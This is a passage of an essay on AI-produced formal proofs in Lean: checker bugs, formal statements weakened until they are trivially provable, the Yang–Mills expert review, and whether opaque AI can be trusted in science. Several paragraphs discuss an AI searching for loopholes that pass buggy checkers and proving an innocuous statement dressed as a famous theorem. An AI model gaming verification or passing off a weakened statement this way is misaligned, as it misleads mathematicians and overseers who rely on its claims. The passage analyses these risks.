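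A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. If two checkers each missed one bad proof in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million, provided that their mistakes were independent and bad proofs arrived at random. But a person or an AI looking for a loophole can search for a proof that passes both, and Kumar could not rule out that the model he used had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

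In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI system specialising in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming the underlying set theory has none. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Relying on the official kernel is slightly circular, but a bug in it would matter here only if it affected this proof.

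Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Bugs in the checker therefore seem a small risk for a proof that several up-to-date checkers accept. They are also much easier to expose than Horizon's were, because anyone can download Lean and test it, whereas Seema Misra's expert could not run his own tests on Horizon.

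Very large proofs are harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check it. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

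### Whether the theorem means what people think

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot tell whether the statement is the one that people care about.

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an AI announces a proof, and its formal statement is: "For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2." This looks right but doesn't require p and q to be different. A proof can use any prime larger than N for both, making the difference 0, and the checker will accept it. The AI has then proved only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago.

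Adding "p and q are different" is enough to repair the statement, but the checker does not require it. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) tested a similar trick on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the altered version, the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels accepted the proof. A reader could have caught the problem by trying the number 20.

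Some wrong statements are less dangerous because they are false, and the AI's failure to find a proof usually exposes the error. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem whose author forgot to exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and no proof of it will pass the computer's check. An error that makes a statement too weak instead makes it easier for the AI to prove.

The statement about twin primes is easy to check, but checking other statements can be a large task. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

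Sometimes the statement checked in Lean covers less than the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who hears only that a paper "has a Lean proof" could easily be misled. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an OpenAI proof in his own field was correct, noting that there was "supposedly" a Lean version. His guess was reasonable, but he had weaker evidence than Aaronson. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code, after finding a sign error of the kind that a checker catches.

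### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to assess it. They spent much of their time comparing the formal definitions with those physicists and mathematicians normally use, according to their statement of 3 November.

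Their later report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. It was harder to judge whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced. The committee found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. As with the twin primes, the proof was valid, but the formal theorem left out part of what people meant. The experts wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

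They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. A proof checker could not have detected this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who first had its ideas.

Some people criticised the committee for holding back OpenAI's material while it checked the claim. The committee still thought a short delay was useful, but decided that a group should not set the policy it applies. On 25 November it released everything else it had received, marked as unassessed. The members' knowledge of physics gave them epistemic authority over the definitions, but they recognised that it did not entitle them to decide when others could see the proof.

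### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

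Solving famous problems is a useful measure of mathematical progress only while it also produces new ideas that others can use. Mathematicians could rarely solve such a problem without finding new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies can now announce solutions faster than anyone can do that work, often without isolating the new methods or citing the people whose ideas they used. The medallists warned that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

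Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that people can study an AI's proof afterwards. He pointed out that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are also too much for one mathematician to absorb. He wrote that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, but that this is not necessarily a flaw.

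The Aaronson-Ambainis proof supports Nguyen, since an exposition was available within days of the announcement. But its four authors had been working on the same problem and were unusually well prepared. Few of OpenAI's 722 papers can have had readers this well prepared. People learn nothing from a proof that nobody studies, and Aaronson himself wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest all the new solutions.

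Jäger's definition makes the disagreement easier to see because it ties authority to a particular goal. A reader who wants a true belief about whether a theorem holds should defer to a good checker. But the checker's verdict is of little use for understanding, which requires the proof itself or someone who can explain it.

### Whether science needs someone to trust

Philosophers had already disagreed about whether scientists may rely on machines that nobody understands. Scientists constantly use results they cannot check, so they have to trust the colleagues who produced them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, holds that scientists can rely on AI but not trust it, because an instrument that breaks can disappoint them but cannot betray their trust the way a colleague who fakes data does.

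Scientists also rely on instruments they don't understand. According to Koskinen, the usual justification is that someone understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Nobody can fill that role for an essentially opaque AI. Koskinen considers treating a scientist and an AI as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole, but the scientist would then have to answer for a process they cannot follow.

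Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers as a counterexample AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody can fully say what it learned in training, but researchers can check its predictions against laboratory measurements of protein shapes. Ortmann argues that relying on an opaque system requires reliability rather than trust, and that trustworthy researchers must have established this reliability with good tests for the task at hand.

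Ortmann seems right that nobody has to understand the network. But people still have to trust the testers, so accountability has moved from whoever makes a prediction to whoever vouches for its error rate. This answers much of Koskinen's worry if the tests resemble how the network is now used.

A formal proof gives stronger assurance than AlphaFold2's record or a medical trial, because a checker examines the answer itself, while a record or trial shows how often a system has been right before. Ninety-nine nonsensical attempts by an AI would be no reason to reject its hundredth proof once Lean had accepted it and experts had confirmed its statement. Formal proofs also largely satisfy Koskinen's condition, because people understand the kernel even though nobody understands the whole AI, and de Moura publicly explained what had gone wrong with the kernel.

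### Why a prediction about a person has no such certificate

A court might want the same assurance about a risk score. A checker could certify that the score follows from a given formula and a given file, but the prediction could still be wrong. CK could have confirmed the calculation by hand with the material that the Viennese court's expert listed.

Suppose two men have identical files, with the same age, convictions and answers to every question. Over the next two years, the police arrest one of them for a new offence and not the other. No one could have proved from the first man's file that he would be arrested, because the same proof would apply to the second man and its conclusion would be false. Adding more facts to the files might help to tell the men apart, but those facts would still only be evidence about what each man is likely to do and wouldn't prove what he will do.

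From such a file, one can establish at most how often people with similar files were arrested. A prediction about a person is also harder to check afterwards than one about a protein. A laboratory can measure a protein's shape whatever AlphaFold2 predicted, but a court that jails a man because of his score can never test the prediction.
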